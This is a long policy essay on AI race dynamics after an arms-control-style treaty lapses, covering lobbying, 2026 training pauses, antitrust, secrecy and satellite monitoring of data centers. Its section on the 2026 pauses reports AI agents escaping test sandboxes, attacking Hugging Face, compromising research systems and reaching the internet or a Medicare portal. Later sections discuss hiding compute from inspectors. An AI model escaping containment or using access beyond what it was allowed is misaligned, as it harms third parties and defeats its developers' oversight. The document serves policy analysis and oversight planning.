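Shearer's employers probably did not cause the failure. Britain wanted many light cruisers to protect its trade routes, while the United States wanted fewer, larger ships with heavier guns, and the two sides could not agree. But the affair is good evidence that contractors will secretly pay to weaken arms control, and that the public may not find out until it is too late to matter.

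AI companies already spend heavily and openly on politics. Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $125 million in a year, according to Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. The committee argues that AI rules would stifle innovation and help China overtake the United States. A company that wanted a treaty to lapse could make the same argument.

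The industry would probably be divided, though. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that safety rules protect large companies from newcomers that cannot afford to comply. If a treaty had the same effect, some of the biggest developers might lobby to keep it while chipmakers and smaller rivals pushed to end it.

### How rivalry sets the speed

No one would need to order the companies to hurry once the limits had ended. Suppose each of five companies, working alone, would reach some important capability at a random time in the next 24 months, with every date equally likely and each company's date independent of the others. With *n* companies, the expected date of the first success is

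24 / (*n* + 1) months.

A single company would take 12 months on average, while the first of five would take four, so the pace would triple without any of the five deciding to triple it. A company that dropped out for good would give up the race but delay the expected date by only about 24 days, from 4 months to 4.8.

The example leaves out companies' reactions to each other, which would usually speed up the race. A developer that hears of a rival's large run may cut its testing short, take chips from customers or start its own run before its engineers are ready. It may do so even if its executives would prefer everyone to go slower.

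A clear lead could weaken this pressure, because a company can pause for about as long as its lead lasts without falling behind. A company three months ahead could stop for six weeks and still finish first. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI now dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. Two leaders could slow the whole field more easily than five, as long as they trusted each other. But after a treaty that had held every company to the same cap, there might be no clear leader.

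Anthropic has already changed its policy because of its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that in February 2026 the company withdrew a promise to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its means of controlling them. Its reason was that a pause by one developer would not make the world safer if others carried on without strong safeguards. If five companies each reasoned this way, they could all keep going even though each would rather stop.

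### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in the summer of 2026. In July about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight's guide to joint slowdowns. On July 20 OpenAI discovered that agents had also compromised its own research systems, and it shut down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

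OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that engineers used the time to strengthen the isolation of research systems and expand monitoring. The company did not restart its largest planned run until August 28, a little over five weeks after the July discovery, and was still delaying some smaller experiments on September 1, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI wrote in a newsletter that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products," and other training continued while customers kept their access.

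Anthropic paused some of its work after its models broke into real computer systems during security tests. It stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by August 31, but some training tasks were still awaiting staff review, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Nolan (2026) noted in Fortune that Anthropic was the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause.

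OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had teams of agents attack its defenses, and they found unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI said it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

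The companies chose when to stop and when to resume. OpenAI itself decided to delay its next model, Astra, in August, and a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay.

These pauses are evidence that a developer can quickly interrupt valuable work. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to stop an activity if a serious alarm sounds and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false. In a breakout, therefore, most of the delay in stopping would come from deciding to stop. But all the pauses were short and partial, and they followed unauthorized actions by the companies' own models, which the companies had good commercial reasons to prevent. The two leading developers also paused at about the same time, so neither fell far behind the other. The pauses do not show whether a company in a breakout would make the harder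 decision to stop a run that was going well because the result might be dangerous.

Anthropic came a little closer to that in November. Although nobody outside the company required it to, it moved the start of training for its next advanced model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no security incident had caused the delay, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

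### The calls to slow down

In July over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for more than voluntary pauses. They signed a letter urging the American government to support international work on ways to "pace" AI research done by AI systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, found the letter's central term vague. It proposed that experts set thresholds for the riskiest kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to shift chips and staff to serving customers or to safety research. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

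On September 12 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that set out three steps:

- Each leading developer would give independent evaluators the access that its own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

Amodei argued that AI now helps build its own successors, so progress could outpace safety work. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

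Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the essay, but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Doing so would delay public access without slowing a breakout. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg implied the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

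Trump rejected the idea within days, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins," as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*. In May he had already put off an order on voluntary reviews of new models because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, according to Ferguson, and in June he signed a weaker version. The White House accord that six companies signed in late September covers controls and audits but not speed.

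Amodei tried again on November 30 with an outline for legislation. It would let the government block the training or use of a model whose abilities had outgrown its safeguards, and have companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, want to go further with a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Democrats will control Congress from January, but any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

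### Can anyone hold the companies back?

People who think companies can pace themselves can now cite the summer's pauses. Amodei also describes how competition for employees can encourage safety. When new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices, he says, those companies soon become more interested in the practice. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a more formal system. Developers would test each model for dangerous abilities, pause some work when a model failed, and notify the others, who would pause similar work until everyone had adequate precautions. The simplest version relies on public pressure instead of law.

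Its weakness is that a company can decline to join, or join and then leave. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the industry should police itself at all and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). The same critic, who supports strict regulation, says developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

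A law would bind companies that are unwilling to slow down voluntarily. Amodei calls regulation of all the leading American developers the most effective way to pace them, and a company would lose little by waiting if it knew its rivals had to wait too. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The government is poorly equipped to regulate the pace today. The federal center that tests advanced models has a budget of about $10 million, according to Ferguson, and IFP thinks it needs at least $84 million a year. A treaty would probably have fixed this by giving officials years of experience monitoring training runs.

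Trump objects to companies or Congress slowing American developers while China advances. Amodei partly agrees. He opposes a full pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and he wants tighter controls on chips to protect the American lead so that companies have time to be careful. thezvi replies that the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and asks whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

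The opinion article in The New Indian Express tests this reasoning against a KU Leuven and Future of Life Institute mathematical model of a two-player race. In one outcome, both players would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In another, the leader pauses and the player behind sprints to catch up. Amodei assumes the second outcome and wants to prevent it by restricting chips. In the model, though, the player behind stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, not when it has fewer chips. According to the article, probably no one could verify a limit on the speed of self-improvement either, since a data center training a successor looks much like one answering customers' questions.

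The foreign-rival argument would be much stronger after a treaty collapsed than it is now. An agreement would have just failed, perhaps because China broke it, and Plan A's remedy, a verified slowdown by both countries, would no longer be available. If the treaty instead expired on good terms, both governments would still have inspectors, records and a channel for talks, so they could slow their companies together more easily than they could today.

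### Does competition law prevent a joint slowdown?

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these as automatically illegal, including agreements among competitors that do nothing but limit output, and judge others by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a promise by rival developers to slow down together could be treated as automatically illegal, in which case a safety motive would be unlikely to save it. An agreement to do joint safety research, with each company choosing its own timetable, would carry much less legal risk.

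In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a safety defense of a ban on competitive bidding. An association of engineers had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that the association could not justify its ban by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI developers would be making a similar claim if they defended an agreement to slow down by arguing that racing is dangerous. An antitrust conviction can cost a company $100 million or more and send an executive to prison for up to ten years, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

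The law leaves companies several ways to slow down. A company may pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Companies may jointly ask Congress to limit them all, and they must obey any limit Congress imposes. They can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan to slow down. The antitrust defense in the Defense Production Act might protect an agreement that the president had approved, though nobody has used it for a slowdown.

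All of these routes except a company pausing alone need the government's help or at least its tolerance. Competition law would therefore hinder a joint slowdown most when the companies wanted one and the White House did not, as seemed to be the case in September 2026. Amodei acknowledged the problem in his essay and suggested that the government mediate or waive antitrust restrictions. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since rivals allowed to agree on how fast to innovate could also use their meetings to keep prices high or keep newcomers out. A narrow waiver, with officials present and a public record of any agreements, would reduce that risk.

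### Telling one project to stop

If a single federal project led the breakout, the president could stop it with one decision. The government would not have to win five lawsuits, or establish that there was a shortage, as it would to ration chips among private companies. Federal contracts normally let officials end the work whenever they choose and pay the contractor's costs. No domestic competitor would gain on the project while it was stopped if the companies had no comparable clusters of their own.

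The nuclear laboratories once stopped testing in this way. President Eisenhower suspended American tests at the end of October 1958, while the Soviet Union and Britain also paused theirs, and the United States did not test again for almost three years. The laboratories continued their weapons research, and when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed two weeks later. A government can quickly halt its own project but can restart it just as quickly if a rival does.

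A president may also not want to stop. Congress secretly funded the Manhattan Project for fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was not close to building one, but the project continued and tested its first bomb two months after Germany surrendered. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for moral reasons once the original reason for the project was gone. Staff who objected to a secret project could not publish an open letter like the one AI company employees published in July 2026.

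With five companies, officials would have to order all of them to stop at about the same time and check that each had obeyed. A company that secretly continued could overtake the four that complied. But a company could also decide to stop by itself, as Anthropic and OpenAI did, whereas in a federal project only the president could make that decision.

Stopping the federal project would also do little to halt the breakout if the companies still owned most of the country's chips. A contractor released from the project could return its engineers and data centers to its own models within days, using whatever it was entitled to keep from the federal work. The president would have to stop the companies too.

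## Could a company-led breakout be kept secret?

Companies could hide only part of a breakout. Chinese analysts could buy satellite images of the data centers, read the permits and estimate how many chips were inside. They would find it much harder to learn that a company had begun a training run far beyond the old limits, discovered a better method or finished a model it had not released. The US government has more ways to find out than the Chinese government. But in late 2026 no federal rule requires companies to report training runs, so US officials might not hear of one until it was over.

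### What gives a buildout away

Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX are publicly traded, so they publish their spending on property and equipment every quarter. They also voluntarily forecast their spending at investors' request. Bond documents add details about particular sites, since lenders want to know which building backs a loan and who has promised to rent it. Chipmakers' accounts provide a partial check, because accounting rules require Nvidia to disclose when a single customer supplies 10% or more of its revenue, though not who the customer is.

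These figures show how much a company is building but give little indication of why. Another 500,000 H100s would cost about $16 billion at the 2025 price, or 7% of what Amazon expects to spend in 2026. Amazon could buy that many without changing its forecast much, and investors could not tell whether the chips were for customers or for one very large training run. A privately held developer has no general duty to publish its accounts.

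Local paperwork is often more revealing. A data center normally needs an air quality permit for its backup generators, and the application may include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. Many local governments put these files online. A large site also needs a power contract, and grid operators announce big new loads years before they supply the electricity. Construction then brings in thousands of workers, and contractors advertise their part in the project to win more business.

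### Finding data centers from above

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI combines such documents with satellite images to map the buildout. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a news story, permit or rumor usually gives a rough location. Analysts then look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. When they read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and confirmed the site by comparing its buildings with an Amazon data center in Indiana. They have also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for one of Meta's.

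Epoch estimates a site's computing capacity from its cooling, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts count the cooling units, measure the fans and calculate

power for computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. They divide the result by the power that each chip and its share of the server need, which gives the number of chips. At a Google building in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. In cases where they had some other figure to compare with, the model's predictions came to between 77% and 118% of it. It can fail badly if someone misidentifies the equipment. Epoch first got 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which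 was far too much for its size, because analysts had taken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Epoch AI counts 99 sites in the database, with 20.4 gigawatts of total capacity. On November 6, 2026, Epoch estimated that the database covered 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. Most of the sites are in the United States, so coverage there is probably higher. The method easily misses sites smaller than 100 megawatts. A building of Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of chips and has no obvious fans outside. Epoch expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power.

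A nonprofit can learn this much from commercial pictures, so a Chinese intelligence agency with its own satellites and informants should learn considerably more. The same method works on Chinese data centers. In November, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that satellite images work best for following construction at a known site. They are poorly suited to finding unknown sites or determining what a finished one is doing. They can also show that a company's claims are wrong. On April 21, 2025, the builder of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that workers had not finished laying the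 foundations. That spring, aerial photographs of xAI's Memphis site showed 35 gas turbines, though the company had been offered permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

### What goes on inside

None of these methods can show what the chips are computing. If a data center's network connections were good enough, a company could switch it from serving customers to training within weeks, and the building would look the same from above. Power use might offer a clue, because Meta's engineers reported in 2024 that tens of thousands of chips training together can make a site's demand jump or fall by tens of megawatts in an instant. But a company could smooth out those swings with batteries or dummy calculations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors would probably struggle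 to identify training from power use alone if a government was trying to deceive them.

They prefer to limit the connections between chips. Inspectors could let a group of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with the outside. The slow connection could carry text to customers but not the much larger flow of data that a big training run needs. Such limits require regular access to the building, so once a treaty had lapsed and the inspectors had left, a rival would again have to rely on counting cooling fans.

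Customers might notice first, because a company that diverted most of its chips to a breakout would have to turn business away, raise prices or slow its service. Competitors would then ask why. A cloud provider would probably see that a developer was using its rented chips differently, even without reading the developer's code. Google owns its chips and trains its own models, so it could keep the secret among far fewer people.

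Better algorithms leave no visible physical trace. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not publish the training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model and described its method in January 2025. The secret had lasted about four months, and DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that the approach worked, since anyone could try OpenAI's product. If OpenAI had kept o1 to itself, rivals would have had less reason to look for the method.

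Developers already keep finished models private for months. OpenAI completed GPT-4's initial training in August 2022 but didn't announce the model until March 2023, and its technical report left out the model's size, hardware and training compute. In a breakout, a company might never release its best model, because it could use the model to build the next one. IFP warns that automated research could widen the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells, and so concentrate power inside the company. Outsiders who judged the company by its products would then underestimate its progress.

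### Legal ways to hide more

The federal government could help a company conceal its work, but only within limits. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires public companies to keep accurate books and adequate internal accounting controls. In 1977 Congress added a national security exemption, section 13(b)(3)(A), which frees a company from those two duties when it cooperates with a security agency under a specific written directive. The agency's head must issue the directive under the president's authority. It expires after a year unless renewed, and the agency must send a yearly summary to the House and Senate intelligence committees. In 2006 President George W. Bush gave the director of national intelligence the power to issue such directives.

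With a directive, a company could record its payments for a secret data center under an innocent heading in its ledgers. It would still have to publish its accounts, and shareholders could sue if those accounts misled them about something important. Separate Securities and Exchange Commission rules keep classified information out of public filings, so a military contractor can leave out what a secret program does. Even so, the filings often reveal the money involved. In July 2025, Lockheed Martin told investors that it had lost $950 million on an unnamed classified aeronautics program.

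The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the patent office withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention if a defense agency thinks publication would harm national security. More than 6,000 such orders are in force. But the law depends on someone applying for a patent, and AI developers usually protect a valuable training method by keeping it secret. An order would also be more effective at stopping a company from publishing a method than at stopping a foreign intelligence service from stealing it.

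A classified contract would keep more of the work secret, but only if the company built the model for the government. The Pentagon could require the company to use staff with security clearances in guarded rooms, and anyone who revealed the work could go to prison. President Obama's 2009 classification order lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. If Google trained a model with its own money and for its own use, officials could not simply classify the weights.

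Atomic energy law has no such limit. Since 1946 it has treated information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel as "restricted data", which is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if the government had nothing to do with it. Congress could write a similar law for AI, but courts have never settled whether the atomic energy rule is constitutional when applied to private research. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had published much of the same information.

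A restricted-data law would also be far harder to apply to AI than to nuclear weapons. In 1946, most of what anyone knew about atomic bombs came from one government project. Today, thousands of people at many companies and universities, in many countries, know how to train large models. The same improvement may help both a customer service product and a weapons program. Congress might be able to protect a few future discoveries, but it could not make secret what researchers already know.

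### The Manhattan Project's secrecy

The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them through industrial contractors such as DuPont, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman. Few knew what they were making. At Tennessee Eastman's plant in Oak Ridge, young women kept the dials on uranium-separation machines within a set range, but nobody told them what the machines did. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, divided the work so that each person learned only what the job required. Newspapers followed a censor's request not to mention atomic energy.

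He and his superiors also kept the secret from most of the American government. In June 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war contracts, asked about a huge plant in Washington State. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him it was secret, and Truman agreed to drop the question. Stimson gave him a full account only in April 1945, almost two weeks after Truman became president.

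The Soviet Union learned much more than Truman did. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, later passed on details of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of it in August 1949, about four years before the date American intelligence had considered most likely.

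Los Alamos was also where secrecy hindered the work most. Robert Oppenheimer, its director, held weekly meetings at which scientists from different groups could discuss the whole problem, because they worked faster that way. This openness also helped spies. An AI company would face a similar choice between letting its researchers share ideas and limiting what any one of them could take away.

Much of what hid the Manhattan Project's factories is now gone. Satellites can photograph a site as large as Oak Ridge, and editors would no longer agree to ignore a data center the size of Central Park. Secrets are also easier to steal. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for copying files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers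 while he worked with companies in China.

Good security could narrow this route. In Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, data centers' outside connections are so slow that copying a model over them would take decades, and guards search for storage devices on everyone who leaves. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) divide the problem into physical security, hardware and software suppliers, staff, and the signals equipment gives off. They warn that developers can't add this kind of security later. A company that started protecting itself on the day a treaty lapsed would be relying on chips, buildings and employees it had chosen for other reasons.

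### How much slower would a hidden project be?

Plan A's forecasters have estimated how much AI compute a government could hide from a treaty's inspectors. In a passage quoted in the discussion under *Additional research for Plan A*, they suppose that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal. They are 80% confident that it could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without leaving unambiguous evidence. Their median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not accounting for the chance that inspectors find the chips later. For the scenario's covert branch, they assume about 500,000, at a time when the world has about 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research.

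The forecasters conclude that the hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion because it would have so few chips. Plan A stops open development only about a year short of that point, and the hidden researchers could read everything the open ones publish. But they would have one two-hundredth of the compute that everyone else had been using for research. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research. On that assumption, the project would work about 14 times more slowly, so a year's progress would take it about 14 years. The forecasters stress that they disagreed among themselves about covert projects and remain very uncertain. Borrowed algorithms could shorten the time considerably.

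A hidden project could train one impressive model even if it were short of chips. At 40% utilization, 500,000 H100-equivalents would complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. But the project would fall behind on much larger runs. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take it about 19 months, whereas a company openly using ten million chips would finish in 29 days.

The chips would also be hard to hide physically. That many actual H100s would need about 700 megawatts, more than enough for Epoch to notice if they were in one place. Keeping every site below 100 megawatts would require at least seven sites. Scher and Thiergart expect a government that wanted to break an agreement to spread its training in this way, perhaps over sites with only a few thousand chips each. Because of this, and because very few companies make the chips, they would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret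 buildings.

Secrecy would also cost a company the money customers would pay to use the hidden chips, about $11 billion a year for 500,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour. The company would have to finance the building without telling lenders what it was for, and recruit experts who could not tell anyone where they worked.

Once the limits had ended, American companies would rarely have a reason to accept the drawbacks of a secret data center. They could train in known data centers and keep the purpose secret. This would barely slow them down, and a rival would learn almost nothing from satellite images. A secret data center makes sense mainly for someone still under inspection, which fits a government cheating on a treaty better than a company taking advantage of the treaty's end.

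### What Washington can see

The federal government can find the buildings and chips more easily than a foreign rival can. It can read tax returns, customs records and utility filings, and it is a customer of most of the large cloud companies. If a treaty had already created a register of chips, officials would start with a nearly complete list and could keep it current through demands under the Defense Production Act.

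Federal officials know little about what runs on the chips, and their knowledge shrank in 2025 because Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement for large training runs. In September 2024, the Commerce Department had proposed making the reports quarterly. Each company would have listed the large runs it was carrying out or planned to begin within six months, and would have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The proposal might have given officials six months' warning of a breakout, but Commerce never issued a final rule.

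The Trump administration did not replace the reporting requirement with anything compulsory. Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5 to get advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. He gave agencies 90 days to plan high-security computing sites and write a classified annex. They had 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect frontier technology, for instance by sharing intelligence on threats, vetting staff and strengthening data center security. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the aim as protecting models and their data centers from foreign adversaries.

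Officials could learn a great deal about the companies that join these partnerships. Federal staff who helped to guard a data center or vet its engineers would probably notice a sudden change in its work. But companies can decline to join, and the memorandum's public text does not require anyone to report a training run or an unreleased model. The memorandum orders intelligence agencies to prioritize collecting information on foreign AI. American law restricts what those agencies may collect on American companies, so the president could end up knowing more about a Chinese laboratory than about an American one.

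Washinmura's *White House to Accelerate AI for National Security, Bans Use for Illegal* (2026), a short news item, reports that Trump also asked major developers to submit powerful models voluntarily for security testing before release. The memorandum contains no such request, which may instead come from the executive order that Trump signed the same week. In any case, testing before release would come too late to reveal a training run and would not cover a model that a company kept for its own use.

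California requires more disclosure from AI developers than the federal government does. Under a state law that took effect in January 2026, large developers must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. IFP wants Congress to pass federal rules on automated AI research, including incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. It also wants the Commerce Department to track where American chips are sold, and intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor compute without other countries' cooperation.

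Without such rules, companies often decide what governments learn and when. In early 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told the staff but not the FBI, because they believed the hacker had no ties to a foreign government. The public found out only when The New York Times reported the breach in July 2024. When one of OpenAI's AI agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, the Australian government depended on the company to tell it, and the company was slow to do so.

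Neither delay involved a hidden training run. A company might be more forthcoming about a discovery that it wanted the government to protect, or less forthcoming if it feared that officials would slow the work or take control of it. Staff would probably limit how long such a secret could last. More than a thousand employees signed July's letter on pacing AI research even though their employers could see that they had, and an employee alarmed by a secret run could call a senator.

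The government has trouble keeping its own secrets too. In May 2026 the White House approved a secret $9 billion request to buy advanced AI chips for the spy agencies. It became public because current and former officials talked to reporters, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). The money would buy about 290,000 H100s at 2025 prices. So even a federal program a little over half the size of Plan A's covert project leaked before it had the chips.

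### Would visible preparation calm a rival or alarm it?

A rival would usually have plenty of warning that American companies were adding capacity, because a large data center typically takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists. China could watch crews clear the land, estimate how many chips the site would hold a year or more before they were running, and begin building its own data centers. But China would have almost no warning that a company had started to train on chips it already owned. The first large run might be over in two weeks, and if Gan's example is roughly right, a country six months behind would need most of a year to catch up.

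Counting a rival's weapons has sometimes calmed an arms race. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961 satellite photographs had led American intelligence to cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The fear of a gap faded, but the United States still went on to deploy about a thousand new Minuteman missiles.

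Satellite pictures of data centers could correct exaggerations in the same way. Companies like to exaggerate how fast they are building because it attracts investors and customers, as the announcement in Ajman did. A Chinese planner who believed SpaceX's target of 13 gigawatts by the end of 2027 might advise Beijing to hurry, but pictures of the building sites might show that there was more time.

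But missiles have only one use, whereas a data center can serve customers one month and train a model the next. Knowing who owns it does not help much, because the same companies do both. China could count the chips correctly and still not know whether they were a threat. The worst time would be the last year before a treaty expired. American companies would be preparing for the expiration, perhaps legally, and China would have every reason to do the same. Neither would be breaking the treaty, but both would already be racing, and each new data center would make it harder for the two governments to agree on an extension.

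The effect of visible preparation would depend on the kind of treaty. If the treaty restricted new data centers, as some versions of Plan A would, a lack of construction would be good evidence of compliance, and a new building would give the other side a clear reason to complain early. If it capped only training, as Finke proposes, construction would not show whether a country was complying. Visible preparation would then be more likely to start a construction race than to prevent one.

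The two governments could reduce the danger by announcing large training runs in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that nobody would mistake a test for an attack. Russia said it would keep to that agreement even when it suspended New START in 2023. Each side can check the other's notices because satellites and radar detect the launches, but the two governments could not check notices of training runs that way. The US government would also need the companies to tell it about a run before it could announce one.
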